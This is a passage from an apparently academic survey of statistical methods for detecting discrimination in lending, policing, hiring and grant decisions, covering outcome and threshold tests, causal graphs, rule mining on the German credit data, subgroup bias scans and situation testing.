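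No method can prove that the data include every relevant attribute. For instance, officers may have frisked people because their answers sounded suspicious, without recording that reason. Jung and colleagues therefore add an imaginary unrecorded attribute to the analysis, vary how strongly it affects both the frisks and the discovery of weapons, and check how much the gaps change. Their results held up even when they assumed fairly strong effects. An analyst of the loan file could do the same, and critics would then have to argue that some missing attribute was strong enough to explain the gap.

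### Comparing success rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how well decisions turned out and so avoids listing every relevant attribute. Suppose 52 of the bank's 65 male borrowers (80%) and 27 of its 30 female borrowers (90%) repay. Since the approved women are safer borrowers than the approved men, the bank may have been accepting only exceptionally good female applicants.

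The test can mislead because it compares averages, while a double standard is a difference in the cutoff, the lowest chance of repayment the bank will accept from each group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches, where a low success rate suggests that officers search on weak suspicion. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against black drivers, even though officers applied the same cutoff to everyone. This problem is called infra-marginality because most of the people in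 each average are well above the cutoff, or margin.

In a study of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, Simoiu and colleagues found that the outcome test appeared to give the wrong result for Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband on 16% of the black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower rate for white drivers suggests bias against them. Simoiu and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a driver had to be to carry contraband before officers would search. The estimates were 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which points to bias against black drivers.

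Their method, the threshold test, needs assumptions about how the chance of carrying contraband varies among drivers, because search rates and success rates alone can't determine the cutoffs. In one invented example, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and succeed in 39% and 44% of the searches. Those figures fit cutoffs of 30% and 35%, which disadvantage the first group, equally as well as cutoffs of 30% and 25%, which disadvantage the second. The Raleigh estimates are therefore only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues offer some support for the estimates: searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers there, which would explain the higher success rate.

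In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a simpler remedy that requires two signs at once. In lending, the test indicates discrimination against women only if the bank approves women less often than men and the approved women repay more often than the approved men. Gaebler and Goel justify the test by first supposing that the bank's cutoff for women is no higher than its cutoff for men. If women are generally the better risks, the bank will then approve them at least as often as men. If men are generally the better risks, approved men will repay at least as often as approved women. The two signs can't appear together in either case, so if they do, the cutoff for women must be higher. With the repayment figures invented above, the test would indicate discrimination by the bank in the loan table, and the analyst wouldn't need to know anyone's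 income.

The proof requires that the share of women among applicants with a given chance of repayment only rises or only falls as that chance increases. This can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other, as in the invented example with two possible sets of cutoffs. Simoiu and colleagues thought such situations quite ordinary. For instance, innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from guilty ones. Gaebler and Goel later checked data on lending, law school applicants, bail and policing and found that the condition held approximately. In simulations based on those data, their test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination. I would give this evidence more weight than the invented example, but lenders know repayment only for approved applicants, so the check relies on estimates.

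Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest.

### Drawing the paths

A causal graph makes it easier to see what each comparison removes. Each attribute is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first influences the second. An arrow from sex straight to the loan decision is a direct path. If sex influences income and income influences the decision, the arrows form an indirect path. A spurious path connects the protected attribute to the decision through a common cause. For example, the region where people grew up may influence both their religion and which branch handles their application. If some branches are stricter, approval rates will differ by religion even if religion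 influences nothing.

Comparing men and women with the same income blocks the path through income. This leaves the direct path and any paths through attributes the analyst didn't record, such as payment history. In *Griggs*, the diploma lies on an indirect path from race to promotion, so holding education fixed blocks the path the Court found unlawful.

*Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) uses such a graph to calculate an explained share. A program repeatedly starts at the point for a group, such as women, and follows arrows at random until it reaches approval or refusal. The explained share is the fraction of walks ending in refusal that passed through a legally acceptable reason, such as a low salary.

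A graph alone is not enough to determine which paths are fair. In Zhao and Chen's example of crime forecasting, race influences income, and income influences the forecast. If the influence of race on income is unfair, they treat the link from income to the forecast as partly unfair too. They add that determining which situation a dataset reflects may require expert knowledge and can even be impossible.

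### Whether sex or race can change alone

Causal claims usually rest on a comparison with what would have happened if one thing had been different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object that a person's sex or race can't be changed while the rest of that person's life stays the same. On their view, being a woman or being black in a particular society partly consists of the work, pay and treatment that go with it, so a graph that shows these as separate effects of sex or race misdescribes what sex and race are.

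Researchers who use causal models have replied with questions that don't require changing anyone's race or sex. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying perceived race or sex, since an experimenter can change what a decision maker believes about an applicant. For example, the experimenter could send a bank two applications that are identical except for the name, one a man's and one a woman's. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested asking how much of a racial gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other attribute, such as income.

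Changing the name on an application is a convincing way to test for direct discrimination. But names can also suggest class or age, so the experimenter must still decide which of these associations belong to the protected attribute. Both applications state the same income, so the experiment does not measure any effect the protected attribute has through income. The objection is therefore strongest against attempts to calculate what a woman's income would have been if she were a man. Counterfactual situation testing also involves this kind of question. Jung and colleagues say that it may be impossible to define the causal effect of race rigorously, and instead measure gaps between people of equal risk.

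### Single decisions and chains of decisions

Recent work improves the statistical comparison but also shows how much it can miss. One method in Ferrara's thesis audits rankings of people, such as job applicants, when the auditor can't see how the system scores them. It removes from both the ranking and the protected attribute whatever the legitimate attributes predict, then tests whether the remainders are related. Another method trains a second model to predict people's protected attribute from explanations of the audited model's decisions, which show how much each input contributed. If the second model predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the audited model treats the groups differently.

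These methods would give different verdicts on a loan model that uses only income. Among people with the same income, the model's outputs are unrelated to sex, so it would pass the comparison that removes the effect of legitimate attributes. But it would fail the test based on explanations, because they would reveal each applicant's income level, and guessing sex from income level is right 80% of the time in the loan table. The choice between these verdicts depends on whether income is a legitimate reason.

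Ferrara also argues for a "structural" view of fairness, in which people's outcomes depend on their connections and their places in rankings. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, study a different kind of structure, in which discrimination in one decision affects later ones. For example, if police discriminate, members of one race will be more likely to have criminal records than equally qualified members of another. An employer who rejects everyone with a record will then carry the effect of that discrimination into hiring, even if they ignore race.

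Bohren and colleagues designed an experiment called an iterated audit to measure such effects, and used it to follow racial discrimination through several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced applicants, which made it harder for those applicants to gain the experience that would have greatly improved their chances later. An analyst who compared only applicants with equal experience in the later rounds would therefore leave out the part of the gap that earlier discrimination had caused, even though experience is about as legitimate a hiring criterion as any. Measuring that part would also require evidence about the earlier decisions, which a file like the bank's doesn't contain because it records only the bank's own decisions.

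## Finding groups and situations where decisions were discriminatory

An analyst who compares men and women at each income level has already chosen where to look, but a bank's records may hold twenty or more attributes, and the discrimination may be somewhere nobody thought to check. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of a lender whose records show no gap between men and women overall, although older women find it extremely hard to get car loans. An analyst who already suspects this can confirm it with ordinary statistics. To find such contexts without a prior suspicion, Ruggieri and colleagues used rule mining, which lists all the patterns that occur often enough in a dataset to be of interest.

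### Rules, support and confidence

An item is one attribute with one value, such as *income = higher*. An itemset is a set of items, such as *sex = woman, income = higher*. Its support is the share of all records that match every item. In the loan table, 20 of the 200 applicants are higher-income women, so this itemset has a support of 10%.

A classification rule links an itemset to a decision:

*sex = woman, income = higher → refused*

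The support of a rule is the share of records that match both sides. Ten higher-income women were unsuccessful, so the support here is 5%. The confidence of a rule is the share of records matching the left side that also match the right side. Here it is 10 out of 20, or 50%. In symbols, for an itemset X and a decision C,

conf(X → C) = supp(X, C) / supp(X).

Such a rule only describes a pattern in the records, and the bank need not have followed it as a policy.

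The number of possible itemsets grows very quickly with the number of attributes, so the analyst sets a minimum support to make the search feasible. Adding an item to an itemset can never increase the number of matching records, so once an itemset falls below the minimum, the program can skip every larger itemset that contains it.

### Extended lift and α-protection

A 50% refusal rate for higher-income women means little until we know how often the bank refused other people with higher incomes. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore split the left side of a rule into a protected group A and a context B. They define the rule's extended lift as

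elift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C).

With refusal as the decision C, this is the group's refusal rate within the context, divided by the refusal rate of everyone in the context. For women in the loan table, it gives:

| Context | Women refused | All applicants refused | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 70% | 52.5% | 1.33 |
| Higher income | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |
| Lower income | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |

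The disparity among higher-income applicants is greater than the overall figure suggests, and among lower-income applicants there is none.

The analyst also chooses α, the threshold at which extended lift becomes unacceptable. A rule is α-protective if its extended lift is below α, and α-discriminatory otherwise. With α = 1.5, the program would flag the rule for higher-income women but not the rule for women in general. Statistics can't determine the right α, because α marks the boundary between lawful and unlawful treatment.

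The group A may be defined by several characteristics together. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that people can face discrimination for a combination of characteristics, such as being a woman and pregnant, even where neither would cause it alone.

Extended lift can miss discrimination when the protected group makes up most of a context, because the group is then compared largely with itself. The lift can never exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the context. Women are 80% of the lower-income applicants in the loan table. Even if the bank had refused all of them and approved every lower-income man, the lift would be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and a program with α = 1.5 would not flag the rule. Comparing women with men, instead of with everyone, avoids this problem.

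### Inferring redlining from a census

The same framework can reveal indirect discrimination in records that omit the protected attribute. In the New York example from the first section, 95% of a neighborhood's residents were in the bad credit class and 80% were black, so at least 94% of its black residents had to be in that class. Pedreschi and colleagues first formalized this inference in their 2008 paper.

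The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let γ be the share of the neighborhood in the bad class and β₂ the minority's share of its population. When the two shares add up to more than 1, at least γ + β₂ − 1 of the residents must belong to both groups. The share of the minority there in the bad class is therefore at least

(γ + β₂ − 1) / β₂.

The extended lift in the example is at least 3.75 relative to the city-wide rate of 25%. This bound is strong because a large share of the neighborhood's residents are in the bad class and a large share are black. If both shares were 50%, the bound would be zero.

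This result concerns black people in one neighborhood. A claim about black people across the city also needs β₁, the share of the city's black residents who live there. Even if none of those living elsewhere were in the bad class, the city-wide rate for black people would be at least

β₁ · (γ + β₂ − 1) / β₂.

If a tenth of them lived in the neighborhood, the bound would be about 9%. That is below the city average of 25%, so the analyst could conclude nothing about the city as a whole.

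Ruggieri and colleagues tested the inference on a set of German credit records by hiding the protected attributes and comparing the inferred bounds with the true values. In one context, 2.7% of all borrowers but 16.7% of young borrowers were in the bad class. Suppose an analyst knows from another source that 95% of the young borrowers in this context are women who are not single, and that at least 70% of such women are young. The formula then gives a lift of at least 3.19 for these women, close to the true value of 3.37. If the analyst knows only that at least 90% of the young borrowers are such women, the bound drops to 1.93.

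At a minimum support of 0.3%, the program inferred 390 rules with a lift of at least 4. However, its outside knowledge came from the complete dataset, which a real investigator would not have. When Ruggieri and colleagues limited this knowledge to rules with at most three conditions, the best result was two rules with a lift of 2.45. Census tables are usually coarse, so the method is likely to work best where a group is heavily concentrated in one place, as in redlining.

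### The German credit study

The German credit dataset, which researchers still often use as a benchmark, contains 1,000 records from a bank. Each record places a customer in a good or bad credit class. Ruggieri and colleagues searched it for direct discrimination against women who were not single, people over 52, foreign workers, and non-residents who were unemployed or unskilled. These are some of the rules they found, with the groups as the dataset's documentation described them:

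| Group | Context | Group members in the bad class | Support | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-single women | Skilled job, employed 1–4 years, owns real estate | 11 of 23 | 1.1% | 2.39 |
| People over 52 | Employed 1–4 years, two existing credits | 5 of 5 | 0.5% | 3.60 |
| Non-single women over 52 | Wants to buy a used car | 3 of 3 | 0.3% | 6.06 |
| People over 52 | Employed 1–4 years, large savings | 2 of 2 | 0.2% | 9.00 |

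Some disparities look small in the rates for the good class but large in the rates for the bad class. In another used-car context, 84.6% of non-single women were in the good class, compared with 96.3% of everyone, a ratio of 0.88. This means that 15.4% of the women were in the bad class, against 3.7% overall, a lift of more than 4. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore define a stricter test, strong α-protection, which checks the lift for both outcomes.

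With a minimum support of 1%, or ten of the 1,000 people in the file, the program found 1.45 million rules that mentioned a protected group. Lowering the minimum to 0.3%, or three people, raised the number to 20 million, and extracting and checking them took about eleven minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Each person matches at least 60,000 of these rules on average, but most of the rules show no great disparity.

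### Chance findings

The lift of 9 in the table comes from a context of 18 people. Two of them were in the bad class, and they were also the only two over 52. If the two bad ratings had been assigned at random, the probability of both going to the two oldest people would have been 1 in 153.

That might convince an analyst who had planned to examine only this context, but a program that examines millions of rules will find many coincidences of this size. Among 1,000 similar contexts in which age made no difference, we expect six or seven to look just as bad. Sorting the results by lift brings such cases to the top, because extreme rates are much more common in very small groups.

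Raising the minimum support excludes the smallest groups, but it also hides any real discrimination against them. In their 2009 paper, Pedreschi and colleagues added significance tests for the measures. Testing a single rule doesn't account for how many others the program tried. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 million rules, a finding would need a p-value below 1 in 400 million, so the rule about two people would fail by a huge margin. This correction is stricter than necessary here because many of the rules describe almost the same people.

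A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged rules. An investigator who can look into 100 cases may accept that about five will be false alarms.

The analyst can also search one part of the data and test the findings on the rest. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups in which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, does this and also controls the false discovery rate. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random sets of people from the unused data, each matching the subgroup's size and mix of outcomes, and checks how often a random set gives an equally extreme result. Splitting the data does little harm in a large file, but in the loan table it would leave about ten higher-income women in each half.

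### Choosing which rules to investigate

Even after these checks, there may be far more rules than an investigator can read. The usual solution is to rank them and keep the top *k*. The ranking depends on the measure, as the loan table shows. Extended lift puts the higher-income context first, at 1.67 against 1.33 for all applicants. If we divide women's refusal rate by men's, the two contexts tie at 2. If we divide women's approval rate by men's, the context of all applicants looks worse, at 0.46 against 0.67 for the higher-income context.

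In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) compared how different measures of discrimination rank rules in the German credit data. They associate the ratio of refusal rates mainly with the EU Court of Justice and the ratio of approval rates with US courts. Of all the pairs of measures, these two had the least overlap in their top rules. An analyst who kept the top 1,000 rules by the approval ratio would miss one in which the protected group's refusal rate was 7.8 times that of other people, even though the thousandth rule by the refusal ratio had a value of only 2.1. This happens when refusals are rare. For example, refusal rates of 16% and 2% have a ratio of 8, but the corresponding approval rates of 84% and 98% have a ratio of 0.86.

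These comparisons used a minimum support of 2%, or 20 people, and the lists agreed even less at lower minimums. Ranking therefore helps an investigator decide which rules to examine first, but it doesn't protect against chance findings. Pedreschi and colleagues treat the top rules only as initial evidence for an analyst to examine by hand. The analyst also has to consider the missing-attribute problem from the previous section, because a rule holds fixed only the attributes named in its context.

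### What the German records contain

The German credit findings have a more basic problem than chance, because nobody can recover a person's sex from the attribute that combines sex and marital status. That attribute uses the same code for non-single women and single men, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), which corrected the dataset's documentation nine years after Ruggieri and colleagues published their study. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that 31% of the people in the file have this code.

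The rule with a lift of 2.39 therefore covers a group that may include many single men, so it can't serve as evidence about women. The old documentation also reversed the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the bank's customers appeared to be German. In one context from the 2010 study, the people labeled as foreign workers were in the bad class at twice the average rate, but they were actually the people who were not foreign workers.

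The outcome column is a problem even for rules about age, which the file records properly. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the column records whether the customer complied with the credit contract, but Ruggieri and colleagues read the bad class as the bank's assessment of a customer, similar to a refusal. Fabris and colleagues point out that everyone in the file had received a loan, between 1973 and 1975. The file therefore contains no refusals, and searching it cannot reveal discriminatory ones. The bank's data also include a deliberately high share of bad loans, so the rates in the rules do not represent its customers in general.

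If the rules about people over 52 are not due to chance, older borrowers in certain contexts had more trouble repaying. Under the outcome test from the previous section, this would, if anything, suggest that the bank had been more lenient with them.

Elsewhere in the same study, Ruggieri and colleagues analyze data of this kind from another bank. They describe its records of 827 loans as a dataset of "behaviors, not decisions" and say that it contains no discriminatory decision to discover. They search it because a bank might turn a pattern in repayment into a rule. If older people in some context repaid less often, the bank might refuse future older applicants because of their age. The German credit results are similarly useful as a warning about what a model might learn from that file.

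The coding errors do not affect the method. Support, confidence and lift are counts and ratios, and the redlining bound is arithmetic that holds whatever the groups are called. The comparison between the inferred lift of 3.19 and the true lift of 3.37 is valid even though the group was not non-single women. However, the study does not show that the method finds discrimination in actual decisions.

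### Searching a model's outputs for subgroups

Later researchers applied the idea of searching many subgroups to the outputs of models. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show that separate checks by race and by sex can miss discrimination against combinations of the two. Suppose a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a model approves every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man. The model passes both checks because it approves half of each sex and half of each race.

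*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presents *bias scan*, a method that looks for the subgroup in which a model's predicted probabilities differ most clearly from the observed outcomes. A subgroup can include several values of each attribute, such as two of five age bands. Four attributes with five values each give 31⁴, or about 920,000, possible subgroups.

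For each subgroup S, the method asks how much the predictions would improve if it multiplied everyone's predicted odds by the same factor q. If p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

score(S) = max over q of [log(q) · Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − p̂ᵢ + q·p̂ᵢ)],

where both sums run over the people in S. Instead of scoring every subgroup, the program takes one attribute at a time, finds the best set of values for it while holding the others fixed, and continues until the score stops rising. This is fast, but it can miss the best subgroup.

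Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes assuming the model's predictions are correct, and estimate how high a score chance alone can produce. A subgroup in the real data counts as significant only if its score is unusually high compared with the simulated scores. This accounts for the size of the search without a separate correction for each subgroup.

They tried the method on the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. After converting the scores to probabilities, they found that the predictions were too low for people with more than five prior offenses (60% predicted, 72% observed) and too high for people with none (38% predicted, 29% observed). They then adjusted the predictions for prior offenses and searched again. The adjusted predictions were too low for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed) and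 too high for 202 women charged with misdemeanors whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (38% predicted, 21% observed).

The last finding is less convincing than the others because it is hard to see why a bias would affect women with scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The choice of scores may partly reflect chance. In their wider tests, Zhang and Neill looked for biases in half the data and then checked them in the other half, where they had the same direction but were smaller.

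Zhang and Neill found no significant racial bias in COMPAS, whereas *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), which extends this kind of scan, found strong racial bias. The two results come from different comparisons. Zhang and Neill compared predicted risk with actual reoffending. The later study also compared defendants with the same outcome, as equalized odds requires. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled black defendants high-risk more often, and the disparity was even more significant for black men. When the 2023 study instead compared defendants with the same prediction, it also found no significant bias against black defendants.

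Kearns and colleagues criticize bias scan for considering every possible subgroup, which they say creates a severe multiple-testing problem. The simulations partly address this objection, but Kearns and colleagues also argue that demanding fairness for every conceivable group makes no sense, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it gets wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups that a simple function of the protected attributes can describe, and show that results for these subgroups carry over to new people if the dataset is large enough.

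Finding an unfair subgroup is provably as hard as the standard machine learning problem of finding a simple function that predicts labels better than a trivial guess. No known efficient algorithm solves every case of that problem, but ordinary learning programs often do well at it in practice, so an auditor can use them. If a program can predict a model's decisions from race, sex and age alone, the people for whom it predicts approval form a subgroup with an unusual approval rate.

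Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so a 50-point gap in a group that is 2% of the population counts the same as a 2-point gap in a group that is half of it. This prevents tiny groups from dominating the results, but it can leave them without protection. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) raises this objection and, like Ferrara, proposes significance tests instead of a fixed threshold.

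DivExplorer, which Eliana Pastor, Luca de Alfaro and Elena Baralis introduced in 2021, again defines subgroups as itemsets. It lists every subgroup above a minimum support and calculates how much a measure, such as the false positive rate, differs between that subgroup and the whole dataset. Bias scan, by contrast, looks for the one subgroup with the highest score.

To use itemsets, an analyst must first divide continuous attributes into bands. In the German credit study, the oldest band began at 52.6 years, so discrimination that started at 65 would have been diluted by younger people in the same band. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) handles age or income directly, without fixed bands, by adapting a technique that psychologists use to check whether a test works the same way for different people. It also distinguishes errors that lean in one direction for a subgroup from errors that are only more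 scattered. Clustering is another way to search for affected groups.

Other recent work focuses on deciding which subgroups to flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats this as a multiple-testing problem and lets the auditor test whether a disparity exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether it differs from zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses a tolerance, and compares several tests by how many false alarms they raise and how many real violations they find. Its simulations divide 1,000 observations among 26 groups, or about 38 per group. Groups this small are a realistic difficulty, since even a fairly large dataset contains few people with any particular combination of characteristics.

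*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of medical risk models for 16 diseases, encountered this difficulty in real patient data. The combination of race and insurance type had an average gap of 0.70 between groups, larger than the gap for any single attribute. But some of the combined groups contained only 30 to 45 patients, and the auditors had planned significance tests only for single attributes. Combining attributes also creates more groups to compare, which tends to increase the largest gap by chance alone. Food security had a smaller gap, 0.185, but it was significant for all 16 diseases. An auditor who ranked the results by size would therefore start with race and insurance, where the evidence was weakest, while one who considered only significance would ignore that combination even though its gap may be real.

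An auditor with access to the model can sometimes make up for the shortage of data. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies how to estimate the largest gap in approval rates between groups by choosing which cases to submit to the model's owner. The estimate is reliable only if the auditor has enough information about every group, so it makes sense to submit more cases from groups that are rare in the available data.

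## Testing whether an individual was discriminated against

A woman who believes that a bank refused her a loan because of her sex needs evidence about her own refusal. The approval rates of men and women help her only partly, since the bank may have had a good reason to turn her down in particular. Investigators have long used situation testing to gather evidence more specific to individual cases. Romei and colleagues describe how investigators pair testers who differ in a protected attribute such as race, give them equivalent qualifications, train them to appear equally suitable, and send both to the same employer or nightclub. A significant difference in how the testers fare is prima facie evidence of discrimination, which proves the claim unless the other side can rebut it.

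Some European countries accept evidence collected by testers, according to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2018), by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Council of Europe. The handbook describes a Swedish case in which law students tested nightclubs and restaurants. Testers usually go to collect evidence and don't want the service, but the Supreme Court found that the students could still bring proceedings for discrimination.

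Nobody can use testers to check a decision that a bank has already made, so Luong, Ruggieri and Turini looked for substitutes among the people in the records.

### Finding testers in the records

Their method examines each member of a protected group who received an unfavorable decision:

1. Measure the distance between this person and everyone else, using only attributes that may lawfully affect the decision. For a number such as income, the distance is the difference between two people divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much incomes vary. For attributes with categories, it is the share of them on which the two people differ.
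2. Find the *k* nearest people in the protected group and the *k* nearest people outside it.
3. Take the refusal rate of the neighbors in the group and subtract the refusal rate of the neighbors outside it.
4. Flag the person as a possible victim of discrimination if the result reaches a threshold *t*.

Suppose the bank refused a woman who earns $42,000 and has spent five years in her job. The standard deviations are $10,000 and four years, and *k* is 4. These are her neighbors:

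| Neighbor | Income | Years in job | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | $41,000 | 5 | 0.10 | Refused |
| Woman | $43,000 | 6 | 0.35 | Refused |
| Woman | $46,000 | 5 | 0.40 | Refused |
| Woman | $40,000 | 4 | 0.45 | Approved |
| Man | $44,000 | 5 | 0.20 | Approved |
| Man | $42,000 | 4 | 0.25 | Approved |
| Man | $39,000 | 5 | 0.30 | Refused |
| Man | $43,000 | 7 | 0.60 | Approved |

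The bank refused three of the four women (75%) and one of the four men (25%), a difference of 50 percentage points, so a threshold of 10 points would flag her. But eight people are not much evidence. If the four refusals had been assigned to these eight people at random, three or more would have gone to women 24% of the time.

A larger *k* reduces the role of chance but brings in people who are less like her. In the extreme case, the method compares every woman with all the other women and all the men, so every woman gets the same result, which would be about 35 points in the loan table from the first section.

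### The Italian funding study

In 2008, the Italian Ministry of University and Research invited young scientists to apply for project grants and received 3,790 applications. Researchers without tenure competed in one program and tenured researchers in another. Reviewers scored each proposal on four criteria, and only those with full marks on all four went on to an in-person interview. Romei and colleagues analyzed only the reviewers' decisions, because few proposals reached the interview and unrecorded factors, such as how well an applicant spoke, may have influenced the interviewers.

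In the untenured program, 3.4% of the proposals led by women and 4.9% of those led by men passed the review. In the tenured program, the rates were 3.9% and 8.4%. When Romei and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on each program, the difference between men and women was significant only in the tenured one.

The researchers then compared each rejected proposal led by a woman with the eight most similar proposals led by women and the eight most similar led by men. They judged similarity by the leader's age, publications and institution, and by the project's costs and field. With a threshold of 10 points, the method flagged 26% of women's rejected proposals in the untenured program and 38% in the tenured one.

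Chance could explain much of this. With eight neighbors on each side, the smallest possible difference above zero is 12.5 points, so a single extra rejection among the women is enough to flag a proposal. As a rough baseline, if every proposal in a program had the same chance of passing, whoever led it, the method would still flag about 21% of women's rejected proposals in the untenured program and 28% in the tenured one.

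Romei and colleagues did not treat the flags as findings. They trained simple models to describe which proposals the method had flagged, picked out four contexts, and ran a regression in each to test whether the leader's sex mattered:

| Program | Context | Men's proposals that passed | Women's proposals that passed | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untenured | Life sciences, at least two young researchers costing €244,000 or more, leader with at most 12 publications and many co-authors | 2 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 90% |
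| Tenured | Physical and analytical chemistry, total cost of €1,358,000 or more, leader aged 35 or under | 2 of 9 | 0 of 11 | 95% |
| Untenured | At least €187,000 for young researchers and €70,000 for established ones | 4 of 16 | 0 of 14 | Not significant |
| Tenured | Leader aged 32 or under, grant request of €310,000 or more | 16 of 131 | 1 of 70 | 99% |

The third context may have an explanation other than discrimination. A larger share of the women's budgets was for established researchers, and the purpose of the call was to hire young ones.

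The significance levels overstate the evidence because Romei and colleagues tested each context on the same proposals in which they had found it. The chemistry result is especially weak because only two of the 20 proposals passed, and if reviewers had picked two at random, both would have been men's 19% of the time. The last context is much larger, and a split as uneven as 16 to 1 would be very unlikely by chance. However, women had 0.42 times the men's odds of passing in the tenured program as a whole, compared with 0.30 times in this context. These estimates are too uncertain to show that young women with large requests fared worse than other women in the program.

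The study gives fairly good evidence of a gap in the tenured program, but much weaker evidence about where in the program it arose. The data also contained no good measure of applicants' research quality, so the gap might have a legitimate explanation.

### Counterfactual situation testing

The results of nearest-neighbor testing depend on which attributes are used to measure similarity. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, used a causal graph to choose these attributes and accounted for how strongly each one affects the decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri changed whom a person is compared with, arguing that if being a woman has lowered someone's salary, it is unfair to compare her with men who earn the same.

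They illustrate this with an invented bank that approves an applicant if

salary + 5 × account balance > $225,000.

The bank's rule does not use sex, but Alvarez and Ruggieri generated the data so that being a woman lowers both salary and balance. The bank refuses a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. The older test would compare her with men who have similar figures. Counterfactual situation testing instead estimates that, as a man, she would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, and compares her with men close to those figures. Both tests compare her with women close to her actual figures.

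The estimate comes from equations for how sex affects salary, and how sex and salary affect the balance. A program uses her actual salary and balance to work out the part of each that her sex doesn't explain. It then changes her sex to male in the equations and recalculates both figures, keeping those parts the same.

This woman illustrates the comparison, but under the test she would probably not count as a victim of discrimination. The modeled man scores 50,796 + 5 × 13,852 = 120,056, far below the cutoff, so the bank would also refuse him and most men like him.

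Writing p_c for the refusal rate among the *k* women and p_t for the rate among the *k* men, the test flags a person if p_c − p_t is above zero. The result is statistically significant at the 5% level if

p_c − p_t > 1.645 · √([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k).

This formula is an approximation and is too lenient for small groups. With 15 neighbors on each side, it treats three refused women and no refused men as significant. But if three of the 30 people were refused at random, all three would be women 11% of the time.

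The invented data contain 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women. With *k* = 15, the older test flags 55 women and the counterfactual test flags 288, including all 55. The older test finds 44 significant cases, and the counterfactual test finds 272.

The bank's rule gives the same decision to men and women with the same salary and balance, so the 55 cases can't be direct discrimination. They arose near the cutoff, where the nearest men happened to be slightly better off. The averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report imply that the women's groups in these cases scored about 224,800, just below the cutoff, and the men's groups about 227,900. Nearest-neighbor comparisons on real records have the same problem, because a small mismatch can change the decision for people close to the cutoff.

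The other 233 women were usually further below the cutoff. The bank refused 99% of the men with figures like theirs, but only 5% of the men with figures like those of the women's modeled counterparts.

We should expect a test to find more cases when it uses the penalties built into the data, but the higher count doesn't make it more accurate. The tests measure different things, much as the explained difference in the loan table depended on whether we corrected women's incomes for unfair pay. A bank could also argue in court that it needs to consider salary and balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept this and present a flag only as prima facie evidence.

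### When a counterfactually fair model is flagged

A model is counterfactually fair to a person if it would make the same decision about their modeled counterpart. The invented bank fails this standard for 376 women, whom it refuses but would have approved as men. When Alvarez and Ruggieri add each woman and her counterpart to the groups being compared, their test flags all 376 and another 44. The bank would have made the same decision about those 44 had they been men, but it refused more of the women similar to them than of the men similar to their counterparts. Of these 44 cases, 31 are significant by the formula above.

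This can happen when a woman and her counterpart are on the same side of the cutoff but she is closer to the people on the other side. If both are just above it, for example, the bank approves both but refuses some women who are slightly worse off than she is. In the 44 extra cases, even the women's groups scored above the cutoff on average, so many of these women had probably received their loans. The woman herself may then have lost nothing, and the flag is evidence about how the bank treats women similar to her.

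### Testing for several protected attributes

Alvarez and Ruggieri also distinguish two ways in which someone can face discrimination on several grounds. In multiple discrimination, a non-white woman, for example, faces discrimination as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person. In intersectional discrimination, she faces it because of the combination of being non-white and a woman. They write that EU law recognizes only multiple discrimination.

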